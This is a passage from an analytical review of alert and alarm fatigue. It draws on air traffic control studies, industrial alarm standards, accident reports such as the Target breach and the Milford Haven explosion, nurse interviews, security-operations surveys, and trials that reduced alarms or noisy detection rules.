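### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

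A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect in the records of 495 such alerts, 45 per cent of them false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) describe the method in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, for a nearly identical set of 497 alerts from five facilities. They used radar tracks to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response and how quickly, and whether the aircraft came too close.

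Air traffic control facilities with a higher false alarm ratio did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more cases of aircraft coming too close together. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

Air traffic controllers watch the aircraft themselves and use the alert as a backup, whereas a SOC analyst may know nothing of an attack until an alert arrives. Controllers can also check an alert immediately by looking at the two aircraft on the same screen. In Manzey and colleagues' chemical-plant experiments, being able to check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect unless people were very busy. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, attribute the result for controllers to their professionalism and constant engagement in the task. These explanations are plausible, but no one has compared controllers who have their own view of the traffic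 with those who depend on the alerts.

Radio recordings show more of what controllers do. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) examined 607 conflict alerts in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The alerts came from five en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports.

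Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the en-route alerts or 44 per cent of the terminal ones. Of the aircraft that received a response, 67 per cent got it before the alert. When controllers first responded after the alert, they took a median of 78 seconds to warn a pilot about other traffic and 88 seconds to give a routine instruction such as a turn or climb. Yet none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, in which a controller lets aircraft come closer than the rules allow.

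Controllers were probably justified in most cases where they gave no response, though similar figures from a hospital or SOC might look like severe alert fatigue. Almost a third of en-route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, which is too short for a controller to recognise the conflict and a pilot to carry out an instruction. About half the aircraft in en-route alerts were on military, training or other special flights, many of which controllers had coordinated in advance.

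Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, describe other causes of unnecessary alerts. The software may raise an alert for a conflict that controllers have already dealt with, because they have no way to tell it so. It may also raise one when two aircraft briefly fly towards each other on curved approaches to parallel runways, even though both will turn before they come too close.

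Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that up to 87 per cent of en-route conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. This figure matches the sum of the 62 per cent of alerts that received no response and 67 per cent of the remaining 38 per cent, for which controllers had apparently already acted. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) counted only the 62 per cent as unnecessary. Both estimates treat an unanswered alert as unnecessary if no error followed, whether the controller correctly judged that no action was needed or overlooked the alert and was lucky.

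Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless warned that so many unnecessary alerts would make controllers less sensitive to real ones. They based this on research in other fields, because their own data did not show how the alerts affected performance.

### Failures that a sample of 495 alerts could miss

The finding by Wickens and colleagues is the best field evidence against a cry-wolf effect, but it has several weaknesses. They looked for changes in an aircraft's path as signs of a response, but a spoken warning need not change the path. In the FAA recordings, about 91 per cent of the aircraft that received a response were warned about other traffic, and only about a third were told to change course, height or speed. If Wickens and colleagues missed many responses for this reason, a real difference between facilities would have been harder to detect.

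The false alarm ratio may also partly reflect how watchful the controllers are. Ruskin and colleagues note that if a controller resolves a conflict before the alert appears, the alert counts as false. A facility with watchful controllers would then have more false alerts, but those controllers would also respond well to true ones, which could hide a cry-wolf effect.

The test is also weak because it compares only five facilities, and a correlation across five points must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The sample contained about 270 true alerts, too few to capture very rare failures. If distrust caused controllers to ignore one true alert in a thousand, the chance of finding even one such case would be about 24 per cent.

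Accident investigations document the rare failures. *Safety Recommendation* (2006), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, covers eleven accidents between 2002 and 2006. In ten, aircraft apparently flew into terrain or obstacles, and the other was a mid-air collision. In several of the eleven, air traffic control software gave a timely warning, but controllers did not warn the pilots.

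In December 2002 an Airbus approaching Guam descended too early. A low-altitude warning stayed on a controller's screen for 75 seconds, with a tone for the first five. The controller heard the tone but did nothing because she wrongly expected a second one if the danger continued. She also said that such alerts "go off all the time". The aircraft hit power lines and came within about 30 feet of houses and the ground before the crew, alerted by a cockpit warning, climbed away.

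In February 2006 two small aircraft collided near San Diego, killing three people. A conflict alert had been on controllers' screens for about 40 seconds, and an alarm could be heard in the background of one controller's radio transmission. The three controllers who should have noticed the alert said they had neither seen nor heard it.

Controllers interviewed after the accidents repeatedly blamed frequent unwarranted alarms. Their accounts are evidence that distrust of alarms can contribute to accidents, but they don't establish how often it does. The NTSB selected cases in which something had gone wrong, and a controller who has missed an alarm has a reason to blame the alarm system. The controller at Guam had also misunderstood how the alarm worked. The controllers in the San Diego case may have learned to ignore the alarm or been absorbed in other work.

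The accidents are consistent with the study of 495 alerts, because distrust could be too rare to affect average response times at five facilities and still occasionally lead to deaths. Even the absence of errors after 1,573 alerts in the FAA study is statistically compatible with a failure rate of about one in 500. The circumstances also differed, since Wickens and colleagues studied en-route traffic and the collision occurred near an airport. Controllers described routine visual flights in terminal areas as a frequent source of conflict alerts.

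More recent data from West Africa show distrust without a high volume of alerts. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts in one region's upper airspace between January and November 2023. Experienced controllers judged 313 of them (99.4 per cent) false. In 258 cases the system had misread duplicate or false positions as separate aircraft, usually because it had failed to merge two tracks of a single aircraft.

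That is about one alert a day for the whole airspace, so the alerts can't have filled anyone's time. Even so, seven of the 26 controllers surveyed said they usually just inhibited false alerts, while the other 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it. Of the 26, 19 said false alerts increased their workload, perhaps because they had to work out the system's error while handling other traffic.

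No incidents occurred, and controllers had other, more accurate warnings with a longer look-ahead time. Only two alerts in eleven months were true, so the records can't show whether controllers who inhibited false alerts would miss a real one. The survey relies on controllers' own accounts, which may differ from what they do while controlling aircraft.

### Limits on alarms in industrial plants

Engineers at refineries, chemical works and other industrial plants have set limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) explains that ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for alarm management, builds on this guide.

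*EEMUA 191* (Nicolson, 2014) describes the third edition of the guide, from 2013, which sets a target of one alarm per ten minutes when the plant is steady and ten per ten minutes during an upset. ABB, which makes control systems, gives similar limits of fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

Emerson, another manufacturer, lists the targets that plants typically use in their reports, along with the levels at which they should take action:

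| Measure for one operator | Target | Take action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms per day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 5% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and treats the flood as over once the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

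Plants need separate limits for average alarm rates and floods because a good average can hide a dangerous burst. If an operator receives 100 alarms in one ten-minute period and 44 during the rest of the day, the average is still only one per ten minutes. Even the flood target allows about 100 minutes of flooding a week, which could include an entire serious upset.

The limits also imply how much time an operator has for each alarm. At the target of one alarm per ten minutes, the operator has ten minutes, at the action level of three, three minutes and 20 seconds, and at ten alarms, one minute. Other work reduces these times. An operator may therefore easily keep up with a given alarm rate when the remedy is to press a button, but find the same rate impossible when each alarm requires diagnosing a fault.

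The limits appear to be based more on professional experience than on experiments. EEMUA says that people who use alarm systems produced its guide, with input from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. To establish a limit experimentally, researchers would need to test congestion directly, which the laboratory studies did not do, and repeat the test for alarms that take different amounts of time to handle.

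Agreement among the published figures adds little support because they are not independent. EEMUA says that ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 are both aligned with its guide, and Emerson says that many plants copy their targets directly from it. The limits given here predate the guide's fourth edition, which came out in late 2024. That edition updates the terminology and adds material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

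By these standards, the supercomputing centre's SOC was in a permanent flood. Automatic blocking left 13,800 alerts a day, or about 96 every ten minutes, which would be more than ten per person even if all nine staff worked around the clock. In the San Francisco intensive care units, a nurse with two patients would hear about 2.5 alarms every ten minutes, which is above the target but below the action level. These comparisons are rough because IChemE defines an alarm as signalling a problem that the operator must act on, and most security and hospital alerts would not qualify.

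Limiting the alarm rate can prevent congestion, but it does not ensure that operators will trust the remaining alarms. The rate of the West African conflict alerts was far below any industrial limit.

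## Accident reports, interviews and surveys

Alarm logs and radar tracks show what staff did but rarely why. After an accident, investigators can try to reconstruct what staff knew and how busy they were. Researchers can also ask people about their work on ordinary days.

### The Target breach

In November 2013 attackers entered the computer network of Target, an American retail chain, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They took the details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

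According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the attackers installed software on 30 November to move stolen data out of Target's network, and updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's FireEye malware detector raised an urgent alert at each installation, and its antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team did not act on the alerts, and it had not allowed the detector to delete malware automatically. Data began to leave the network on 2 December, and Target learned of the theft ten days later from the Department of Justice.

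Target's staff had about two days between the first FireEye alerts and the start of the theft, so a backlog of a few hours would not explain the failure. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, who cite press coverage, Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed an alert and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which ignored it. If so, the alert had already passed the first round of triage, which makes the number of alerts a less likely cause, though senior analysts can be overloaded too.

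The committee's staff gave no figures for how many alerts Target received, what share were false or how many analysts were on duty. Their only comment on trust was a conjecture that analysts might have taken the alert, which had the generic name "malware.binary", for a false positive if the detector went off often. They based their account on news articles and outside analyses, and wrote it before Target had finished its own investigation. The case shows that a correct alert can go unanswered at a large company, but it is poor evidence for congestion or distrust.

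False alarms may have contributed indirectly. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that most SOCs avoid automatic responses because acting on a false alarm could disrupt the business. A team that distrusts its detector this way needs a person to act on every alert, including the correct ones.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists an excessive number of alarms among the causes, because it made the operators' response less effective. In later guidance on alarm handling, the regulator reported that two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

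The alarms came at 25 a minute, 25 times the usual industrial limit of ten in ten minutes. Even if the two operators had divided them perfectly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. A third operator would have raised this to about seven seconds. Nobody can diagnose a fault that quickly, so this is a clear case of congestion, whether or not the operators trusted the alarms. Many alarms in such a flood may be true, because one fault can disturb many measurements.

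The alarms were only part of the problem. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Even with plenty of time, an operator who believed the valve reading could have looked for the fault in the wrong place. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but might not have prevented the explosion.

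### Alarm-related deaths in American hospitals

The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) covers 98 alarm-related events that American health care organisations reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty of the patients died and 13 suffered permanent loss of function. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, counted four major contributing factors, and an event could have more than one:

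| Contributing factor | Events |
|---|---|
| Staff had inappropriately turned alarms off | 36 |
| The alarm system was absent or inadequate | 30 |
| Staff could not hear the alarm in all areas | 25 |
| The alarm settings were wrong | 21 |

Many of these events may have had little to do with alarm fatigue, because staff cannot tire of an alarm that does not exist or that they cannot hear. Staff who turned alarms off may have been fed up with them, or they may have had a good reason and then forgotten to turn them back on.

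The Joint Commission nevertheless calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor. Its separate list of factors also includes inadequate staffing, but it gives no counts for either. It estimates up to several hundred alarms per patient per day, of which 85 to 99 per cent need no clinical intervention. These are general estimates and do not describe the wards where the patients died.

In 2010 a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury when alarms sounded for a rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen. Staff came only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing, and he later died. The Joint Commission, which took the account from the *Boston Globe*, does not explain what the staff were doing during that hour.

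The reports still influenced policy. ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal* (2013) notes that the Joint Commission made alarm management a national safety goal for 2014.

### Why investigators find ignored alerts

Accident investigators start with a disaster and work backwards. If someone ignored a relevant alert, the investigators are likely to find it, and they already know that it mattered. Their reports rarely cover the thousands of alerts that staff ignored without harm, or the attacks that analysts stopped after checking a doubtful alert.

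Where alarms are frequent, investigators can also find an ignored alarm that had nothing to do with the accident. In the San Francisco intensive care units, monitors raised 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or nearly eight an hour. An investigator who examined the last hour before any death there would probably find several alarms, and some might have been unanswered but unrelated to the death. This objection does not apply to Target, where the alerts did concern the attack.

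Even when an ignored alert turns out to be relevant, ignoring alerts of its kind may have been reasonable at the time. Suppose a SOC drops 50,000 doubtful alerts a year and one of them turns out to be a real attack. Spending five minutes on each would have taken nearly 4,200 hours, or more than two analysts' working time for the year. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on the likely loss. It probably would have been for a theft on the scale of Target's, but one cannot tell from an accident report alone how often ignored alerts lead to such losses.

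The Joint Commission warns against using its reports to draw conclusions about how often alarm-related events occur, because reporting is mostly voluntary and covers only a small proportion of them. Alarms that caused no reported harm were also far more numerous than those that did. A single hospital with 10,000 alarms a day would have had nearly 13 million in the period over which the Joint Commission collected its 98 reports nationwide.

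Security breaches are similarly hard to count. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), the record of a hearing on the Target case, the committee's chairman said that federal agents had told more than 3,000 companies in the previous year that they had been hacked. He was certain that many more breaches never came to light. Congressional staff reconstruct only some breaches, and the ones they choose may be unusual.

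Accident reports are more useful for showing that a particular kind of failure can happen. The Milford Haven case is the most informative of the three about congestion because its evidence is the number of alarms per operator. Even without a comparison with uneventful days, it is clear that two people can't deal with 25 alarms a minute.

### What security analysts think of false positives

Interviews avoid some of this bias because researchers do not have to wait for a disaster. Before their interviews with 21 practitioners, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in SOCs. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and only two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. But the respondents were divided on whether these detectors were inadequate for finding attacks. Six agreed that they were, seven disagreed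 and seven were neutral.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 analysts and managers and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Kokulu and colleagues instead highlighted analysts' limited visibility into the machines they had to protect, tools that were hard to use, and a lack of training.

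The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a false positive. Most of the alerts that practitioners complained about to Alahmadi and colleagues were benign triggers, where the rule had worked as intended. An analyst who does not count these as false positives could truthfully call false positives a minor problem while spending most of the day on alerts that turn out to be harmless. The two studies also asked different questions. False positives can be frequent without being serious if analysts can dismiss them quickly, and neither study measured how long that took.

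The interviews contain evidence of both congestion and distrust. One analyst said that when a badly written rule fires constantly, nobody has time to review all its alerts. The analyst who put false positives at 99 per cent added that "we still have to look at them", so a low opinion of alerts does not always lead people to ignore them. Another had little respect for alerts that came without an explanation, but much more for those that combined evidence from several sources. Analysts' trust therefore varies between sources of alerts, and depends on both how often the alerts are right and whether analysts can understand them.

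Some SOCs pass too many alarms on to their customers. Five of the seven in the study monitored other companies' networks for a fee. An engineer at one of them said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they reported many to be safe. Takáts's model predicts the same behaviour in banks threatened with fines.

These samples are small. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers they could reach, and five of their seven security operations centres were in Britain. Interviews like these can reveal causes that researchers had not considered, but they cannot show how common each cause is.

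### How nurses choose between alarms

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, interviewed 15 nurses and five nurse managers at a large Beijing hospital in 2023 and 2024. The interviewees' accounts fit all three explanations of alert fatigue. One nurse described congestion, saying that when several patients' alarms sounded at once she put emergencies first because "I can't split up". An intensive care manager said that ventilator alarms set off by a patient's coughing often stop before anyone arrives, so he might gradually stop paying attention to them, which fits the cry-wolf effect. Two nurses said that two or three days off helped them respond well, which suggests attention decline or stress rather than distrust.

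Several nurses also described uncertainty about who should respond to alarms. One sometimes failed to notice an alarm but was sure that colleagues would. Another said it was hard to know whom to blame when something went wrong with an alarm. If each nurse expects someone else to respond, an alarm can go unanswered even when several nurses have time and believe it is real. Adding staff could then worsen the problem unless each alarm were clearly assigned to someone.

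*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, drawn from interviews conducted with 15 nurses in Taiwan in 2018. A nurse who was bathing a patient heard a ventilator alarm for a colleague's patient. The colleague was doing paperwork and had assumed that the alarm was for someone else's patient.

The Taiwanese nurses also adjusted the alarm settings. They began with the standard settings and, as they gained experience, learned to widen the limits for stable patients while keeping them tighter for those in danger. One explained that if an alarm still kept sounding after she had adjusted the limits, something might really be wrong. Widening the limits gave her fewer alarms and made the remaining ones more informative. But a manager in Beijing warned that if a nurse switched off a monitor's alarm after a patient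 died, it could stay off for the next patient without anyone knowing.

Experience did not always make nurses less responsive. One Taiwanese nurse recalled a patient who had pulled out a breathing tube, bled heavily and died. She thought a faster response might have saved him, and said she was now on alert for every alarm. A single serious miss can therefore offset the effect of many false alarms. A manager in Beijing, by contrast, said she was sometimes less attentive because alarms so rarely led to harm.

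Lu and colleagues interviewed the nurses and also observed them at work. They called the nurses' coping strategies effective but did not report measured response times. Nurses' own impressions of their speed may be wrong, as the conflicting Dutch and Philadelphia findings about parents' presence suggest.

### Surveys of ignored alerts

Security companies often publish figures for the share of alerts that teams ignore. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports one such survey. *Anton’s Alert Fatigue* (Security Boulevard, November 2024), by the security specialist Anton Chuvakin, collects several others and calls much of the data "befuddling, conflicting and useless".

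| Reported by | Figure and wording | Respondents | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davison | 28% of alerts uninvestigated, on average, for lack of time or resources | 250 IT and security professionals | Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs |
| Security Boulevard | 62% of an average 3,832 daily alerts ignored | Not stated | Not stated |
| Security Boulevard | 67% of daily alerts that analysts are unable to deal with | Not stated | Not stated |
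| Security Boulevard | 40% of SOC teams ignore alerts entirely | Not stated | Not stated |

The 40 per cent is a share of teams and the other figures are shares of alerts, so they cannot be compared. An analyst may also have seen an uninvestigated alert and dismissed it after a quick look. Differences in wording or between the respondents could account for much of the gap between 28 and 67 per cent.

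The way a survey asks about false positives also affects how serious they appear. Maundrill (2026) reports in *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* that Filigran, a security software company, asked 168 people at a trade show what wasted the most time. The most common answer, chosen by 26 per cent, was false positives and low-priority alerts. Many of the other 74 per cent might still have called their alerts overwhelming if asked.

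Some of Prophet Security's figures are hard to reconcile. The average investigation took about 75 minutes, and more than a quarter of organisations received over 500 alerts a day. An organisation that investigated 72 per cent of 500 alerts at that speed would need 450 hours of work a day, or 56 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The supercomputing centre's SOC had nine people. The 75-minute average probably covers only alerts that need a full investigation, and analysts or software must close many of the rest much faster.

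Prophet Security has a commercial reason to emphasise the shortage of time, since its product is meant to relieve it. The figure may still be right, but the wording attributes the uninvestigated alerts to a lack of time or resources, so it can't show whether teams also skip alerts because they distrust them. The figures also depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. ASIS International describes a survey of 300 people responsible for physical security, such as guards and building alarms, at American organisations. They were confident about handling their current volume of alarms, but only 19 per cent always met their own targets for response and processing times.

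Such surveys can support the claim that many teams leave some alerts uninvestigated and believe they are short of time. They can also reveal practices that alert logs would not. In the Prophet Security survey, 40 per cent of respondents said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered doing so, because they could not investigate the resulting alerts. This figure combines the two groups, so it does not show how many had disabled rules.

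In the survey, 60 per cent of respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. This result has the same selection problem as the accident reports. An organisation that received 500 alerts a day and left 28 per cent uninvestigated would accumulate about 51,000 such alerts a year, and one serious incident among them would be enough for a respondent to answer yes.

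## What happened when alerts were reduced

If people miss alerts because they have too many, removing some should quickly help them deal with the rest. Trust may take longer to recover, since people have to notice that the remaining alerts are more often right. Silencing true and false alarms at random would separate the effect of overload from that of distrust, because it would free up time without making the alarms more reliable, but no hospital would put patients at risk this way.

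A higher response rate after a cut in alarms is not always an improvement. Suppose a ward has 100 alarms a day, ten of them actionable, and nurses answer eight of the ten. The hospital then changes its alarm limits, which removes 60 alarms, including the two actionable ones that nurses used to miss. The response rate for actionable alarms rises from 80% to 100%, but nurses help no more patients than before.

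Evaluating a reduction in alarms requires data on how staff responded and whether patients were harmed, as well as on the number of alarms. Few studies have all three. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, a review of hospital research, found only limited direct evidence that alarm management improves nurses' surveillance, reduces their mental workload or makes patients safer.

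### Fewer alarms on the ward

The *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* found eight studies up to April 2015 that tried to reduce monitor alarms, each in a single hospital. Six of them reported a clear reduction:

| Change | Setting and design | Effect on alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | Recovery room, randomised | 61% fewer |
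| Disposable instead of reusable heart-monitor wires | Cardiac unit, randomised by group | 29% fewer alarms for lost or faulty connections |
| New electrodes every day | Two adult units, before and after | 46% fewer per bed |
| Wider limits and new priority levels | Adult step-down unit, before and after | 43% fewer |
| Wider limits and new priority levels | Cardiac unit, before and after | 89% fewer audible alarms |
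| Wider limits, delays, daily electrodes and earlier end to monitoring | Children's ward, tracked over time | From 180 to 40 per patient per day |

Hospitals can greatly reduce alarms, but five of the eight studies made several changes at once, so nobody can tell which change worked. The 89 per cent figure covers only audible alarms, and some of the alarms counted as removed may still have appeared silently on the screen. The review does not list response time among its main results.

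The randomised trial in the recovery room shows that reducing alarms can do harm. With the lower oxygen limit, 6 per cent of patients had a genuine episode of low oxygen lasting more than a minute, compared with 2 per cent under the standard limit of 90 per cent. Nurses who heard the alarm at 90 per cent could presumably give oxygen or wake the patient before the level fell further. Fewer alarms may have made the nurses more attentive, but not enough to make up for the lost warning time.

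Hospitals can also delay an alarm for a few seconds, so that it never sounds if the reading recovers. The same trial's data suggested that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit. But it would have delayed the warning when a patient's oxygen fell suddenly and severely.

Other programmes reported no such harm. The team on the children's ward found no case in which staff missed a sudden deterioration. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes an American programme that adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rate by 15 per cent and cut non-actionable alarms by 43 per cent without compromising safety. Serious deteriorations are rare, though, so a study of one unit could easily miss a small increase in harm.

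One ward in the older review put every patient on an oxygen monitor, with wide alarm limits and a delay that together kept alarms to only about four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell by almost half. But the benefit could have come from introducing monitoring for all patients rather than from keeping alarms low, and the study gives no earlier alarm rate for comparison.

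### Randomised trials that measured harm

Doctors in intensive care override about 90 per cent of drug-interaction warnings, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, and about 84 per cent of those overrides appear justified. By these figures, doctors wrongly dismiss roughly one warning in seven.

In one trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched in random order to software that warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the rate of high-risk combinations was 12 per cent lower with the new software, after adjustment for other differences. Staff also monitored more of these combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

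This trial is the strongest evidence that removing unimportant alerts can improve the response to important ones. However, four of the nine units had no interaction warnings before the trial, so the software added alerts there. Doctors in the other five units received fewer and more relevant warnings, so they may have responded better because they had more time for each warning or because they trusted the warnings more.

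*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling leaves a bed or chair. All 18 wards were in Melbourne and began with their usual practice. Over ten months, pairs of wards switched in random order to using fewer alarms or none.

Representatives of the hospitals decided in advance that the alarms would be worth using only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 bed-days, compared with a usual rate of about ten. On wards that reduced their alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed-days. The upper confidence limit was just below two, so reducing the alarms narrowly passed the test. On wards told to eliminate them, the estimated increase was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so eliminating them failed because an increase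 of two or more could not be ruled out.

The wards did not follow their instructions closely. Those that were supposed to use a few alarms stayed within the target range in only 22 of 45 monthly measurements, which makes any real difference in falls harder to detect.

The trial also provides little evidence about fatigue, because Pu and colleagues did not measure responses to the remaining alarms. They cite earlier research in which nurses outside the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive. A patient who has stood up may have fallen by then, so these alarms might prevent few falls even if nurses had plenty of time and trusted every alarm. Wards with fewer alarms also did not report significantly fewer medication errors, although a reduction might be expected if the alarms had been interrupting other work.

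### Did nurses respond better?

Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, recorded responses to alarms. They wrote a manual for an intensive care unit in southern Iran and taught it to 60 nurses in six four-hour sessions covering electrode care, delays and alarm limits. Two observers watched the unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours afterwards.

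| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 694 | 522 |
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical faults | 142 | 267 |
| Alarms answered by nurses | 299 (43%) | 324 (62%) |
| Alarms answered by anyone | 396 (57%) | 347 (66%) |
| Effective responses | 270 (39%) | 245 (47%) |

Nurses answered a much larger share of alarms after the training, partly because they took over from assistants and other staff. But the total number of alarms answered by all staff fell. If staff had already been answering as many as they had time for, they should have kept answering about 396 and left only 126 unanswered, but they left 175. This counts against congestion, although there were more true alarms after the training, and those may take longer to deal with.

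The improvement fits restored trust better, since the share of alarms that were true rose from a fifth to a half. But the training can't easily explain why the number of true alarms nearly doubled. The unit may have had sicker patients in the second period, and nurses would have had good reason to respond to them. False alarms for breathing rate fell from 107 to six, a third of the total reduction in false alarms, and one or two patients with poor signals could have caused most of the 107. The study had no control group, so it can't rule out these possibilities.

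*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* included a control group. Nurses who used the reminder adjusted alarm limits, cancelled unnecessary measurements and suspended alarms before procedures more often than the controls did. Their response times also improved, but the study reports this as a comparison of the same nurses before and after, so the improvement could be due to practice or to knowing they were being measured.

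Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) concluded from a pilot project in one intensive care unit that new default alarm settings and ordinary staff training did not do enough to improve alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*).

Customising alarm settings for each patient could remove more of the useless alarms, but someone has to do it. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, note that nurses may not customise alarms because of competing demands and alarm fatigue itself. The nurses who most need fewer alarms may be especially short of time to do this. In the Iranian unit, 86 per cent of alarms still came from monitors without personal settings after 24 hours of training.

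### Writing quieter detection rules

Security teams can cut alerts by improving the rules that produce them. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, examined about 30 million alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC over 390 days, during which the SOC reported 42 incidents. Only 791 of its many thousands of rules produced any alerts that called for investigation. About 80 per cent of those rules produced less than one such alert a day, while a few very noisy rules caused most of the work.

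One noisy rule raised an alert whenever someone requested the administrator page of a program called ColdFusion. Most of its alerts concerned servers that did not run ColdFusion and so were not at risk. The rule could have checked whether the server granted the request. Teuwen and Zambon derived six principles for designing rules from 54 such noisy rules and interviews with two experts. They then compared 182 rules, in six groups of rules for similar threats, to estimate how each principle affected the number of needless alerts per day.

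| Principle | Effect on needless alerts |
|---|---|
| Detect the attack itself, not something that often accompanies it | 78% fewer in a group of 81 rules |
| Alert only if the attack succeeded | 36% fewer in a group of nine rules |
| Limit repeated alerts about the same event | 99% fewer in the same nine rules |
| Make exceptions for known harmless activity | No significant effect |
| Match features common to many versions of an attack | More alerts in three of the six groups |
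| Look for those features in more than one position | No significant effect |

The last two principles are meant to catch more attacks, and one of them clearly makes rules noisier. A designer therefore has to accept some extra work to get wider coverage.

The result for exceptions is surprising because exceptions are a common remedy. But only eight of the 182 rules had any, and people tend to add them to rules that are already noisy, which would hide any benefit.

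These percentages measure the drop in alerts, but analysts can close identical alerts together, so limiting repeats probably saves much less than 99 per cent of their work. The SOC also counted only successful attacks as incidents, so every alert about a failed attack counts as needless in the comparison. That is usually reasonable, but a failed attack launched from inside the network can mean that an intruder has already taken over a machine.

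To test the principles, one of the SOC's senior analysts rewrote some of its noisiest rules. On a public dataset of simulated attacks, the new rules detected the same successful attacks as the old ones with far fewer alerts, in one case three instead of 320. The SOC then ran both versions for 27 days, and the new rules produced 167,245 fewer alerts, a reduction of 98 per cent.

The live test was too short to show whether the new rules missed real attacks. The SOC had recorded 42 incidents in 390 days. At that rate, about three would occur during the 27-day test, and other rules might have detected all of them. Teuwen and Zambon also did not measure whether analysts investigated the remaining alerts faster or more accurately.

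Switching rules off is simpler than rewriting them, and it seemed to help students in the university SOC experiment find one of two attacks. But it can also remove protection that the team still needs. Ten of the 42 incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, so a SOC that routinely disabled old rules would have had no alerts for nearly a quarter of them.

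### Exclusions that nobody revisits

Staff often quiet a noisy rule by adding an exclusion for the harmless activity that triggers it, rather than disabling the rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* traces what happened to such exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. The collection keeps every earlier version of each rule, so the study could compare 8,234 changes to the rules' logic over nine years.

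Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended the period narrower and only 37 wider. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so growth in the number of rules does not explain the trend.

The study used survival analysis to estimate how long exclusions last, which accounts for exclusions still in place when the records end. It estimated that 89.9 per cent remain after one year and 86.7 per cent after three. Three quarters of withdrawals came within a year of the exclusion being added, and almost none came after two years.

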